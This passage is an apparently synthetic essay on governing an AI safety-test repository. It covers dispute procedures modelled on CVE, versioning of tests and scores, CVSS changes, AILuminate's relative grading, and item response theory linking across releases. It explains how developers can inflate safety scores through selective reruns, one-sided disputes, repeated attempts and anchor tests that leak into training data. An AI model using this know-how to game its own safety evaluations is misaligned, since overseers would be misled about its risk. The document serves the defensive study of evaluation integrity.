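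The public record of a restricted test would contain an identifier, a broad category such as "biology", the date, the reviewers' organisations and a hash. The custodian would run the test in a secure environment and publish only results pooled with those of other tests. If a safeguard failed in a way that a developer could fix, the custodian would describe the general problem to the developer without sharing the test. When the test stopped counting towards the score, the repository would mark its record as retired, but the content would stay secret until specialists judged it safe to release.

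## How tests are disputed, corrected and withdrawn

Reviewers will miss some faults in tests, and a developer whose chatbot has failed a test has good reason to look for them. The developer may say that the fasting-plan test is unfair, that the scorer misjudged a reply, or that the tester ran the chatbot with the wrong settings. CVE has had a written procedure for disputes since 2022.

### CVE's dispute procedure

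Suppliers, researchers and other users can all dispute a CVE record. A supplier might argue that its product is working as intended, for example, or a user might find that the record has too little detail for anyone to reproduce the flaw. The policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted had these steps:

1. The person disputing the record sends a written rationale, with evidence, to the CNA responsible for it.
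2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute in writing within three business days.
3. The CNA decides within another five business days. If it extends that period by more than 15 business days, the person can take the dispute to the Root.
4. If the CNA agrees with the dispute, it changes the record. Anyone unhappy with the outcome can escalate to the Root and then to the top-level Root, which follow the same steps.
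5. The Council of Roots, which consists of the top-level Roots, may then take the case. Its decision is final.

If the dispute is found valid but the CNA still won't change the record, a CNA of last resort tags the record "disputed" and adds an explanation. Without extensions, a case that went through all four levels would take 32 business days, or a little over six weeks.

The CVE Board approved a new version of the policy in July 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledged that many people had found the process complex and opaque, and promised clearer guidelines.

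A disputed record stays published, and people can still use it. CVE's rules require the programme's members to show the "disputed" tag and the explanation of the dispute wherever they display the record. Nobody should use a rejected record any more, but its number stays on the list so that people who come across it know it is invalid.

The "disputed" tag on a CVE record can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the CVE programme's podcast We Speak CVE. In October 2025, members of the CVE Board discussed what to do about records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides and let users decide what the flaw means for them. A test repository can show both sides in a test's listing, but someone must still decide whether the test counts towards the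 repository's official score.

### How often people dispute CVE records

Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, counted rejected and disputed records in January 2026 for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the identifier | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication, no dispute tag | Rejected after a dispute tag | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
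| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

Of the CVE records labelled 2025, 1,648 (4.1%) were rejected. Nearly 94% of those had never been public, typically because a CNA reserved an identifier and then found that the flaw was a duplicate or not a vulnerability. Only 138 records, about one in 300, were still disputed or had gone from disputed to rejected, and 18 of them (13%) were rejected. That share was similar for 2023 but 44% for 2024, so a dispute tag doesn't reliably predict whether a record will be rejected.

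These figures leave out many disagreements because they don't count complaints that a CNA dismisses, or resolves by fixing the record without tagging it. Records from late 2025 had also been public for only a few weeks.

Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the process is so difficult that few people bother, or because most records are basically fine. Most records probably are fine, but the programme has admitted that people found the process opaque, which suggests that difficulty also deters some disputes.

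A bad record also stays undisputed if nobody takes the trouble to challenge it. In a mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall (2025), participants complained about apparently bogus records for two programs, dnsmasq and Bison. A CVE Board member suggested disputing them and offered to do it if nobody else would. A test repository therefore shouldn't treat a lack of disputes as evidence that its tests are good.

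### What three disputes show about incentives

CVE-2023-42282 concerns "ip", a popular software package that checks whether an internet address is public or private. A researcher reported that the check was unreliable, and the flaw was rated critical. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), the package's maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious" because programs would rarely run the check on an address supplied by an outsider. He asked for the record to be marked as disputed, and he archived the project. Other users replied by describing situations in which the bug could do real harm.

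The researcher could gain recognition from a critical record, while the maintainer had to deal with everyone whose security software showed a warning, so both had reasons to interpret the evidence in their own favour. Hazard tests create a similar conflict between a contributor who wants credit for exposing dangerous behaviour and a developer who wants a better score, so neither should decide the dispute.

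The second case involved curl, a data-transfer tool with roughly thirty billion installations. The curl project is the CNA for its own code. It had fixed a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate, but declined to assign an identifier because an attack would require several very unlikely conditions. The post *a CVE dispute*, on the blog of curl's lead developer (daniel.haxx.se), describes the bug reporter's appeal to MITRE. The dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for the project's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, received much the same answer each time, and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June.

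That took 134 days. CVE Board members had discussed the underlying problem in January and agreed that coordinating by email across several organisations was inefficient and made cases hard to track. A test repository should keep each dispute in one shared file so that nobody has to send the same explanation repeatedly.

The post also argues that every CVE record makes security teams around the world check and update their software, work that the project itself doesn't have to do. This is a good reason not to publish trivial flaws, but it is also convenient for a project judging its own code, which is why it mattered that MITRE's review came from outside the project.

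In the third case, two CNAs assigned identifiers to the same flaw. SecurityWeek's *Two CVEs, One Critical Flaw* (2025) reports that the security firm Outpost24 found a serious flaw in CrushFTP, a file-transfer product, and asked MITRE for an identifier on 13 March 2025. Outpost24 planned to keep the details private for 90 days. CrushFTP warned its customers on 21 March. Five days later the flaw still had no public identifier, so VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-2825. MITRE assigned CVE-2025-31161 the next day, but the security industry was already using VulnCheck's number.

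Outpost24 complained that VulnCheck had not contacted it or CrushFTP first. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2825* (2025) shows that MITRE rejected VulnCheck's record as a duplicate on 4 April, removed its description and references, and directed readers to the other number. CVE's usual criteria for choosing between duplicates are popularity and time of publication, and both seem to favour VulnCheck's number. MITRE may have had good reasons, but it was choosing between two identifiers, one of which it had assigned itself.

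VulnCheck had a reason to act quickly because it sells vulnerability intelligence to customers who want to hear about new flaws early. It was able to because MITRE had taken two weeks to answer Outpost24. If a test repository takes months to correct a bad test, developers are likewise likely to publish their own "corrected" scores, and readers may adopt them.

### Who decides a dispute about a test

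The three complaints about the fasting-plan test need different evidence, and they affect different scores.

| Complaint | Evidence needed | Who should decide | Scores affected if the complaint is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is unfair | The conversation, the scoring rule and replies from several unnamed systems | Clinicians who did not write or approve the test | Every system's |
| The scorer made a mistake | The reply, the verdict and the scoring rule | Two people who don't know which system wrote the reply | This system's, and any others with the same mistake |
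| The system had the wrong settings | The agreed settings and a log of the run | An engineer from outside the testing team | This system's, on every test run with those settings |

The authority that admitted the test can correct obvious mistakes, as a CNA does. If it rejects a developer's complaint, the developer should be able to appeal to a panel with no ties to the contributor, the authority or any developer whose system has taken the test. The contributor should have a chance to reply. VulDB, one of the CNAs, requires anyone who disputes an entry to supply reasoning and proof, and adds their statement to the public entry if the dispute is reasonable. A test repository should publish unsuccessful objections too, because another developer may later raise the same point with better evidence.

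Deadlines need a clear starting point. The CVE Board acknowledged in January that people had misunderstood CVE's 72-hour limit for assigning an identifier. The limit is meant to run from the decision that a vulnerability exists, not from the first report. A repository could start its deadline when it receives a complete written objection.

When a complaint about settings leads to a rerun, the tester should repeat every test that used the wrong settings, including the ones the chatbot passed. Rerunning only the failed tests can lower the failure rate even if the settings made no difference. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply half the time on 100 of 1,000 tests and never on the others. It will fail about 50 tests, or 5%. If the tester reruns only those 50 and keeps the new results, the chatbot will pass about 25 of them and its failure rate will drop to 2.5%.

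Disputes about held-back tests are harder, because a developer can't easily argue about a test it hasn't read. If the repository reveals every test that a developer disputes, the developer can learn a large part of the held-back set by disputing every failure. An independent expert could instead read the test on the developer's behalf under a confidentiality agreement. The repository would still have to replace any test it revealed to a developer.

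Developers could also use AI to write an objection to every failed test. Limiting how many disputes a developer can have open at once would protect the panel's time, and the repository could exempt developers from the limit if most of their earlier objections had succeeded.

### What happens to scores during a dispute

The repository shouldn't remove a test from the score just because someone has disputed it, or developers could improve their scores by filing complaints. It also shouldn't freeze all scores during a dispute, since one developer could then delay a rival's good result.

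A better approach is to keep counting the test, mark it as disputed, and also publish the failure rate without it. If a chatbot fails 40 of 1,000 tests and its developer disputes ten of those failures, the repository would report a failure rate of 4% and note that it would be 3% if the panel withdrew all ten tests. Readers could then see how much the dispute affects the result. The repository should suspend a test immediately only if it is plainly broken or unsafe to run, and should then suspend it for every system.

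### Correcting and retracting records

CNAs can edit a published CVE record, and the record doesn't clearly show what has changed. Beardsley had to search the history of the programme's files to find out which records had once been disputed. Every Eval Ever avoids this problem because its maintainers publish corrections and retractions instead of editing records. According to Batzner and colleagues, the maintainers make the final decision in contested cases.

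The collection also keeps results that disagree. It holds both conflicting LLaMA 65B scores as valid records, and the accompanying information shows that they differ. Neither needs correcting, because each accurately reports what one piece of software produced.

If the fasting-plan test's scorer passes any reply that mentions a doctor, a test repository should likewise publish a corrected test under a new version number and keep the faulty one on file with an explanation. If the test can't be fixed, the repository should retract it but keep its identifier, its text and the reason for the retraction. MITRE removed the text of VulnCheck's record to prevent accidental use, but researchers need a retracted test's text to understand old safety scores based on it. The repository may still have to restrict or delete dangerous or illegal content.

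How the repository treats old scores should depend on why the test changed. If the test was faulty from the start, the repository should recalculate every affected score and publish the new figures beside the originals. If clinicians have since adopted a stricter view of fasting advice, the earlier scores were correct by the standard of their time, so the new rule should apply only to later tests. Similarly, changes to CVE's rules don't apply to existing identifiers and records.

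### How fair decisions can produce a biased score

Developers have little reason to dispute tests that their systems pass. Suppose 100 of a repository's 1,000 tests are faulty and give more or less arbitrary verdicts. Chatbots A and B each fail 60 of the 900 sound tests and 40 of the faulty ones, but not the same 40. A's developer disputes all 100 of A's failures, while B's developer disputes none. The panel correctly withdraws the 40 faulty tests that A failed and keeps the 60 sound ones.

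| Tests counted | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| The 960 left after A's disputes | 60/960 = 6.3% | 100/960 = 10.4% |
| The 900 sound tests | 60/900 = 6.7% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

The two chatbots are equally safe, but A now looks much safer. If B's developer also disputed its failures, both rates would be 60 out of 920, or 6.5%, and the comparison would be fair again. A small company may not have the staff to examine 100 failures, though, so the process would tend to favour large companies.

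The collection also becomes more lenient over time. Developers will find overly strict tests and have them withdrawn, but a fasting-plan test that passes any reply mentioning a doctor could remain for years. Average failure rates would then fall even if no chatbot had improved.

The maintainers can reduce this bias by checking tests that nobody has disputed. In the example, A originally passed 900 tests, of which 60 were faulty. If the panel checked 100 of those 900 at random, it would find about seven faulty ones. The maintainers would then know that dozens more probably remained, although anything from about 25 to 125 would be plausible with a sample of that size. The panel shouldn't know which tests are disputed, because it might look harder for faults in those.

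When the panel finds a fault, the maintainers should check the whole collection for it, including tests that the complaining developer's system passed. They should also accept disputes from users, researchers and rival developers, who have more reason to point out that a test is too easy. They should publish how many disputes each developer has filed, how many succeeded and how much the developer's score changed as a result.

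## How test and score versions are recorded

When maintainers correct a faulty test, the same chatbot may get different results on the old and new versions. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the correction therefore needs to know which version produced each score. A score can also change for other reasons while the model stays the same.

| What changes | Example with the fasting-plan test |
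|---|---|
| Test wording | The user asks for a "cleanse" instead of a "fasting plan" |
| Test selection | The repository adds 200 more tests about disordered eating |
| Scorer | A new AI scorer fails replies that suggest skipping late snacks |
| Weights | Self-harm starts to count twice as much as fraud |
| Software | The program running the test drops the message that mentions the disorder |
| Sampling settings | A higher randomness setting makes an occasional dangerous reply more likely |
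| Access route | The chatbot's website has a safety filter that its programming interface lacks |

LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the MMLU exam, 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference comes entirely from the testing software. Two programs might test a model on the same question in different ways. For example, one could compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer's letter, and the other could compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer's full text.

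Batzner and colleagues describe two programs that calculated different perplexity scores for Llama-2-7B from the same total error. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. One program used the average error per token (a word or part of a word) and reported 5.47. The other used the average error per word and reported 8.79.

They also reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two sets of results covered different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, some official replies were blank and scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers that earned a few points. Blank replies like these would have made the model look safer on a hazard test.

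### What Every Eval Ever records

Every Eval Ever, the shared archive of test results, tries to keep enough information with each score to explain such differences. Its format has five parts:

- **Source:** who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the result comes from a test run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** its name, and the company or software through which the tester reached it.
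- **Settings:** the randomness setting, the maximum length of a reply and similar choices.
- **Result:** the score, its uncertainty, the range of possible values, and whether a lower number is better.
- **Individual replies:** an optional file with each prompt, reply and verdict.

Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and the archive marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. This lets the archive accept old results, but many of them are hard to interpret. The platform that ran the model is unknown or missing for 98% of results. The randomness setting is included in only 23% of results, averaged across the 31 formats in which they arrive.

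A repository that runs its own tests can require complete records. The models' individual replies are especially worth keeping, because the repository can rescore them if it changes its scorer, even after a developer has withdrawn the model. If it changes a test's wording, it has to run the model again, which may no longer be possible.

### How Inspect Evals numbers its tests

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, starting with 1-A. The number rises when a change could make new results incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when people who run the test may have to change their own code. Neither ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

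If someone corrects "fating plan" to "fasting plan" in the user's message of the fasting-plan test, the test becomes 2-A, because the chatbot now receives a different prompt and may recognise the request more easily. Correcting a typing error in the test's description would not change the version, because the chatbot never sees the description.

The maintainers then fix a scorer that passes any reply mentioning a doctor, and the test becomes 3-A. Later they add a parameter for the number of messages between the mention of the eating disorder and the request. If the default setting leaves the conversation unchanged, old and new results remain comparable, but older copies of the test will fail if someone tries to set the parameter, so the version becomes 3-B. If the default changes the conversation, the version becomes 4-B.

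Contributors can follow the scheme easily, and a changelog describes each version change. But a higher number means only that results may differ, and the spelling correction raises it by as much as the scorer fix. Tests in the same set also change version together, so a test's number can rise when the test itself hasn't changed. A repository could make the numbers more useful by running the old and new versions on a few systems and publishing the difference in results.

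### What changed between versions of CVSS

CVSS, the severity formula for software flaws, has produced scores from 0 to 10 since at least version 2, but the same score can mean different things in different versions. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* dates version 2 to 2007, version 3.0 to 2015 and version 3.1 to 2019. Version 4.0 followed on 1 November 2023, according to NVD.

According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), version 3 of CVSS added an input for whether an attack needs a user's help, such as clicking a link. It also added Scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Version 2 gave a flaw's impact 60% of the weight and the ease of attack 40%, while version 3 adds the two and caps the total at 10. Version 4.0 replaced Scope with separate ratings of the damage to other systems, according to the Eclipse Foundation.

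Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory, scored 5.0 (medium) under version 2 and 7.5 (high) under version 3. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still lists Heartbleed's version 4.0 score as pending. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, noted that the score for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat fell from 9.3 to 7.8 and the score for one called POODLE fell from 4.3 to 3.1. The gap between the Acrobat flaw and Heartbleed shrank from 4.3 points to 0.3. Since some scores rose and others fell, nobody can convert old scores to new ones by adding a fixed amount.

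The personal guide *v3.1 vs v4.0* scores a flaw in Confluence, a program for sharing documents at work, at 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0. The same facts give 9.8 under the version 3.1 formula. Malwarebytes' *How CVSS v4.0 works* (2025) warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

CVSS records each score with a text string that states the CVSS version and the value of every input. Anyone can use the string to recalculate the score, or compare two analysts' strings to see which inputs they disagree about.

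### How far people disagree when they use CVSS

Two people can also get different scores from the same version of the formula. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues recruited 196 CVSS users, most of whom use it at work. Each rated four of eight security problems under version 3.1.

Participants had the most trouble with Scope, which records whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared Scope ratings, about 60% of participants said the damage stayed within the component and 40% said it spread. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement never exceeded 0.08.

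The researchers chose inputs that experts found difficult, so people probably agree more often on other inputs. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who used the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one, such as from medium to high. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. A person's rating can therefore change even when the flaw, its description and the formula all stay the same.

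Earlier studies also found disagreement. In a study of version 2 with 384 participants that Wunder and colleagues cite, 38% of ratings gave a different severity level from NVD's.

NVD and a CNA can also publish different ratings for the same flaw. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 44,180 flaws that both had rated under CVSS version 3.1. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), they disagreed on at least one of the eight inputs for the median flaw. This may overstate the problem, because NVD's analysts sometimes accepted a CNA's rating without adding their own. If every such case counts as agreement, the share falls to 48% (of 288 CNAs).

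Zhang and colleagues asked NVD and several CNAs why ratings differed. Some differences came from mistakes, but in other cases both sides had good reasons for their ratings. Disagreement has declined since 2025.

### When the scorer changes but the formula doesn't

NIST's decision in April 2026 to stop routinely duplicating CNAs' severity scores makes scores harder to compare over time. If average severity rises after April, flaws may have become worse, or CNAs may rate them more harshly than NIST's analysts did. A chart that labels all the scores "CVSS 3.1" would not show that the scorer had changed.

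NIST also used to re-analyse every enriched record that was later modified. It now does so only when it knows that the change materially affects its analysis. The repository should therefore record who or what assigned each hazard score and when, as well as which scoring rule they used.

CVE's ban on applying rule changes retroactively works well for identifiers, because a name assigned under older rules is still useful. But people will compare old scores with new ones even if the scoring rules have changed. So when a repository adopts a new scorer, it should rescore the saved replies and publish the new scores beside the originals, as it would after correcting a faulty test.

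### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate's grades are based on a reference system derived from "accessible" models, which Ghosh and colleagues define as having fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the two accessible models with the best results and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference, overall and for each hazard. At least two accessible models therefore always earn "Good" or better.

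As small open models improve, the reference becomes harder to match. Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 2.4% of prompts, and neither the chatbot nor the prompts ever change:

| Reference system's rate | Chatbot's rate divided by the reference's | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | Good |
| 1% | 2.4 | Fair |
| 0.6% | 4 | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want expectations to rise as safer systems become available. The grade is useful for choosing a chatbot today but misleading for judging whether a particular chatbot has become more dangerous, so a repository that uses relative grades should always publish the underlying failure rate too.

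"Excellent" is the exception, because it requires a rate of no more than 0.1% regardless of the reference. If the reference reached 0.2%, "Very Good" would also require a rate of no more than 0.1%, so any system that qualified for "Very Good" would also qualify for "Excellent".

Relative grading reduces the effect of scorer errors. AILuminate's scorer more often mistakes safe replies for violations than the reverse. If it doubles the measured violation rate of both the chatbot and the reference, the ratio between them stays the same. The errors don't cancel if the scorer wrongly flags one system's style of reply more often. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty can span more than one grade.

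MLCommons also requires anyone who publishes a score to give the benchmark's version number. Once MLCommons has replaced that version, the publisher must label the score obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. Scientific papers may report new results from an old version only alongside results from the newest one. These rules protect buyers, although researchers studying trends will still need the old results.

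### How long a benchmark stays useful

Even an unchanged benchmark can lose its value as developers train on it or learn to get around it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well 26 benchmarks guard against this and other problems. Its framework, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce the risk.

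A benchmark earns points for each precaution it takes. For instance, BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts such runs, which BenchRisk estimates makes the problem 70% less likely, so AILuminate earns 0.56 of the 0.8 points. BenchRisk then converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. MLCommons reports a median of 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5. Most of the low-scoring benchmarks were academic ones whose authors had published their data so that others could check and reuse it.

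MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but six of its 11 authors also worked on the AILuminate paper: Sean McGregor, Vassil Tashev, Chris Knotz, Kongtao Chen, Alicia Parrish and Heather Frase. BenchRisk also began in MLCommons' working groups and was first used to assess an earlier version of AILuminate, then AILuminate itself. McGregor and colleagues mark AILuminate's score to show the overlap. They also acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they assessed first, because they spent more time listing the precautions taken in those benchmarks.

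The longevity score also measures precautions, and there is little evidence yet that it predicts how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared the score with AI systems' progress on seven benchmarks, but say the sample was far too small to support a conclusion. Keeping AILuminate's prompts confidential very probably protects the benchmark better than publishing them would, but its longevity score of 75 is not independent evidence of how much better.

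Confidential tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Without seeing the questions, a developer can try many versions of a system and keep whichever scores best. Competitors made about 10,000 scored attempts at the private ARC-AGI puzzles over four years, and the organisers suspect that the entries became too closely fitted to those puzzles. A repository should therefore limit how often each developer can take the official tests, and publish the number of attempts.

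### Replacing tests that no longer tell systems apart

MLCommons plans to replace AILuminate's prompts based on how they perform rather than on a fixed schedule. It will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, that nearly every system passes, or whose results have become closely correlated. It plans to use item response theory, a statistical method from school and professional exams. The method uses many systems' results to estimate how hard each prompt is and how well it separates safer systems from less safe ones.

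Whenever MLCommons adds or retires prompts, it will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language across the whole collection. If it finds a gap, it will ask contributors for prompts to fill it.

Rotating tests keeps a benchmark informative, but it can make an unchanged chatbot look worse. Suppose a chatbot fails 50 of 1,000 tests. The maintainers replace 300 tests that every system passes with 300 harder ones, and the chatbot fails 30 of those. It now fails 80 tests, so its failure rate rises from 5% to 8%. The maintainers would need statistical linking to put the two results on the same scale.

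A test can also be worth keeping when every system passes it. If every chatbot passes the fasting-plan test, the test doesn't help rank them, but the result is good news about a real hazard, and next year's chatbot might fail. The repository could move the test to a small set of basic safety checks that it runs on every new system and reports separately.

### Continuous changes or frozen releases

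A continuously changing collection can add a test for a new hazard within days and drop a faulty test immediately. But two chatbots tested a month apart may be scored on different tests. Even if the repository records every change, a buyer is unlikely to work out which changes affected which score.

A frozen release gives every system the same tests and scoring rules. It also gives developers a fixed target. Any mistake in the release affects every score until the maintainers issue a correction. If the release stays in use too long, it will miss new hazards and its confidential tests will have more time to leak.

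A repository can get most of the benefits of both frequent updates and stable versions by admitting and listing tests continuously but calculating official scores only from numbered releases, perhaps two a year. Each release would fix the version of every test, the weights, the scorer and the software. For example, release 3.0 might still contain version 3-B of the fasting-plan test after contributors have improved it to 4-B.

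If a panel withdraws a faulty test from release 3.0, the maintainers can issue release 3.1 without it and recalculate every system's score from the saved results. They would hold new tests until release 4.0. Six months might be too long to wait to test for a serious new hazard, so the maintainers could test for it at once and report the results separately.

When release 4.0 appears, the maintainers should run it and the previous release on several systems. If those systems' failure rates rise from about 4% to about 6%, readers will know that the new release is harder. The maintainers have to do this while the systems are still available, so they should budget for it in advance.

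### What a citable score must state

A score that someone might quote in a contract or a news report needs enough detail for readers to know what it can be compared with. The record for an invented chatbot might look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | 3.1 |
| Tests | 1,000 held-back tests, six of them disputed |
| Weights | All tests count equally |
| System | Chatbot A, version 5.2, with its developer's standard instructions |
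| Access and dates | The developer's programming interface, 3–5 June |
| Settings and software | Randomness 0.7, one reply per test, testing program 2.4 |
| Scorer | AI scorer 2 under scoring rule 4, with people judging 60 uncertain replies |
| Missing replies | None, after staff reran three tests that had ended in errors |
| Result | 40 failures, or 4.0%, with a plausible range of 3.0% to 5.4% |
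| Tester | The repository's staff, in the developer's second official attempt |

The range assumes that the tests are unrelated and that the scorer makes no mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Few people will copy the whole table, so a citation could be as short as "4.0% (release 3.1, run 482)". Anyone could then use the run number to look up the rest. The record can identify a confidential scorer by its version number without revealing which AI models it contains.

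After replacing the release, the repository should keep this page online, add a notice pointing to newer results, and date any correction to the page. Ghosh and colleagues left AILuminate's first results out of their paper because MLCommons might update them on its website, so anyone who quotes a grade from the site should give the date they looked it up.

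## How scores from different test sets can be compared

Suppose chatbot A failed 4% of the tests in release 3.1, and chatbot B failed 5% of those in release 4.0. If the new release is harder, B may be safer. The simplest way to find out is to run A on release 4.0 as well. If A fails 8%, B did better on the same tests.

Reruns take a lot of work when there are many old systems. With 40 systems and 1,000 tests, every release requires 40,000 replies. If people judge 60 uncertain replies per system, they must also give 2,400 verdicts. Reruns are impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model.

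If the two releases share some tests, the maintainers can compare A and B on those alone, using saved results. This works well if 600 of the 1,000 tests carried over. With 50 shared tests, a 4% failure rate is two failures, and the comparison is nearly useless. Statistical linking makes better use of a small overlap. It estimates from the shared tests how much harder the new release is, then compares the systems on all their results.

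### Item response theory

MLCommons plans to use item response theory to decide which AILuminate prompts to replace. The same method can put scores from different releases on one scale, as exam boards do when they write new questions every year. It gives the chance that a system passes a test as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where *t* is the system's safety level, *b* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates safer systems from less safe ones. A system whose safety level equals the test's difficulty passes half the time. If *a* is 1, a system two points above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system two points below passes 12%. If *a* is 3, those figures are 99.8% and 0.2%.

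Software estimates all these values at once from a table of passes and failures. The table doesn't determine where the scale starts, because adding 0.5 to every safety level and every difficulty leaves all the predicted pass rates unchanged. *BRIDGE* (2026), which ties the scale to how long tasks take people, explains that the size of a point is also arbitrary. So if A scored 1.3 on release 3.1 and B scored 1.1 on release 4.0, nobody can tell which is safer until someone aligns the two scales.

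### Anchor tests

Anchor tests stay the same in both releases, so their difficulty should too. If their estimated difficulty changes, the scale has probably moved. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard without using anchor tests to link the two versions. Scores from versions 1 and 2 were no longer comparable. Some tasks from BIG-bench appear in both versions and could serve as anchors.

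In the simplest case, *a* is 1 for every test. If the anchors' average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, the maintainers should add 0.5 to every new score. This raises B's score from 1.1 to 1.6, above A's 1.3. The adjustment does not change the predictions. B is 1.4 points above the average anchor both before and after it, so B should pass a test of that difficulty about 80% of the time.

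If the size of a point also differs between the scales, the general formula is

old-scale score = A × new score + B

A new score is converted to the old scale by multiplying it by A and adding B. One common method calculates both numbers from the difficulties of the anchors, the tests that appear in both sets. A is the standard deviation of those difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one, and B is their old average minus A times their new average. If the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.0, A is 1.2. If B is 0.56, a new score of 1.1 then becomes 1.2 × 1.1 + 0.56 = 1.88. The maintainers must also divide each new test's discrimination, *a*, by A.

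*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses a more robust method. It first discards any anchor whose estimates haven't stabilized. It then chooses A and B so that the anchors' predicted pass rates match as closely as possible at every ability level, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. It also repeats the linking for many plausible sets of estimates to show how uncertain A and B are.

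That uncertainty can be large. Suppose 20 anchors imply shifts with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The margin of error on the average is then about 0.3, which is about as large as the difference between A's and B's scores after linking, so the maintainers shouldn't declare B safer. With 80 anchors, the margin would be a little over 0.1. Linking error moves every system in the new release up or down together, so it doesn't affect comparisons within that release.

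### Linking through shared systems

The maintainers can also run the same systems on both releases and see how their scores change. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links parts of a benchmark this way, and notes that a language model can answer every question in a large exam, which people can rarely do.

Open-weight models are the best choice for this job, because the repository can keep a copy and run it for years. A copy saved in 2026 can't have trained on a test written in 2027. The saved copies will eventually be much less safe than new models, though, and may fail so many of the harder tests that their results reveal little about those tests. The maintainers should therefore add a few newer models to the set with each release.

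A hosted model is riskier because its developer may change it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, developed a check for this. They collected new replies to 500 tests from 16 hosted models and compared each model's pattern of passes and failures with earlier records. The method correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models among the 16.

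### How accurate the method is on safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also carried out the largest study so far of item response theory on safety tests, with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. They estimated the tests' difficulty from three-quarters of the models, then checked how well they could predict the remaining models' full scores from a few tests.

Their most efficient method was adaptive testing, in which software picks each test based on the results so far. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive tests predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a correlation of 0.92–0.94), at 1–3% of the cost. The advantage shrinks quickly as tests are added. With 50 tests, random selection predicted scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking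 via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks.

The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 questions each, one for each type of safety they had identified. The error was about 24%, 15% and 3% lower than with random questions, so careful selection hardly helped in the third case.

These results mainly show that reruns can use far fewer tests. A repository that can't run 1,000 tests on every old system might manage 50. The results are weaker evidence that releases can be linked over several years, because the researchers split one pool of models at random instead of predicting later models from earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that the same tests may be less informative for future models.

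### How leaked anchors can hide a decline in safety

Anchors stay in use longer than other tests, so they have more time to leak into training data. MLCommons notes that even developers with policies against training on test data have trouble keeping it out of their training sets.

Suppose a developer's chatbot scored 2.0 on the old scale, and its successor scores 1.1 on new tests that haven't leaked. The correct adjustment adds 0.5, so the successor should score 1.6 on the old scale, a clear decline. But 5 of the 20 anchors have leaked, and current systems pass them so often that each of the 5 appears 3.2 points easier than it should. That lowers the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale from −0.3 to −1.1 and raises the adjustment from 0.5 to 1.3.

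| | Safety score on the old scale | Failure rate on a test of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 2.0 | 12% |
| Successor, correctly linked | 1.6 | 17% |
| Successor, linked with leaked anchors | 2.4 | 8% |

The successor is less safe than the old chatbot but appears safer. Every other system's score in the new release is also 0.8 points too high, so a published chart would show the whole industry improving.

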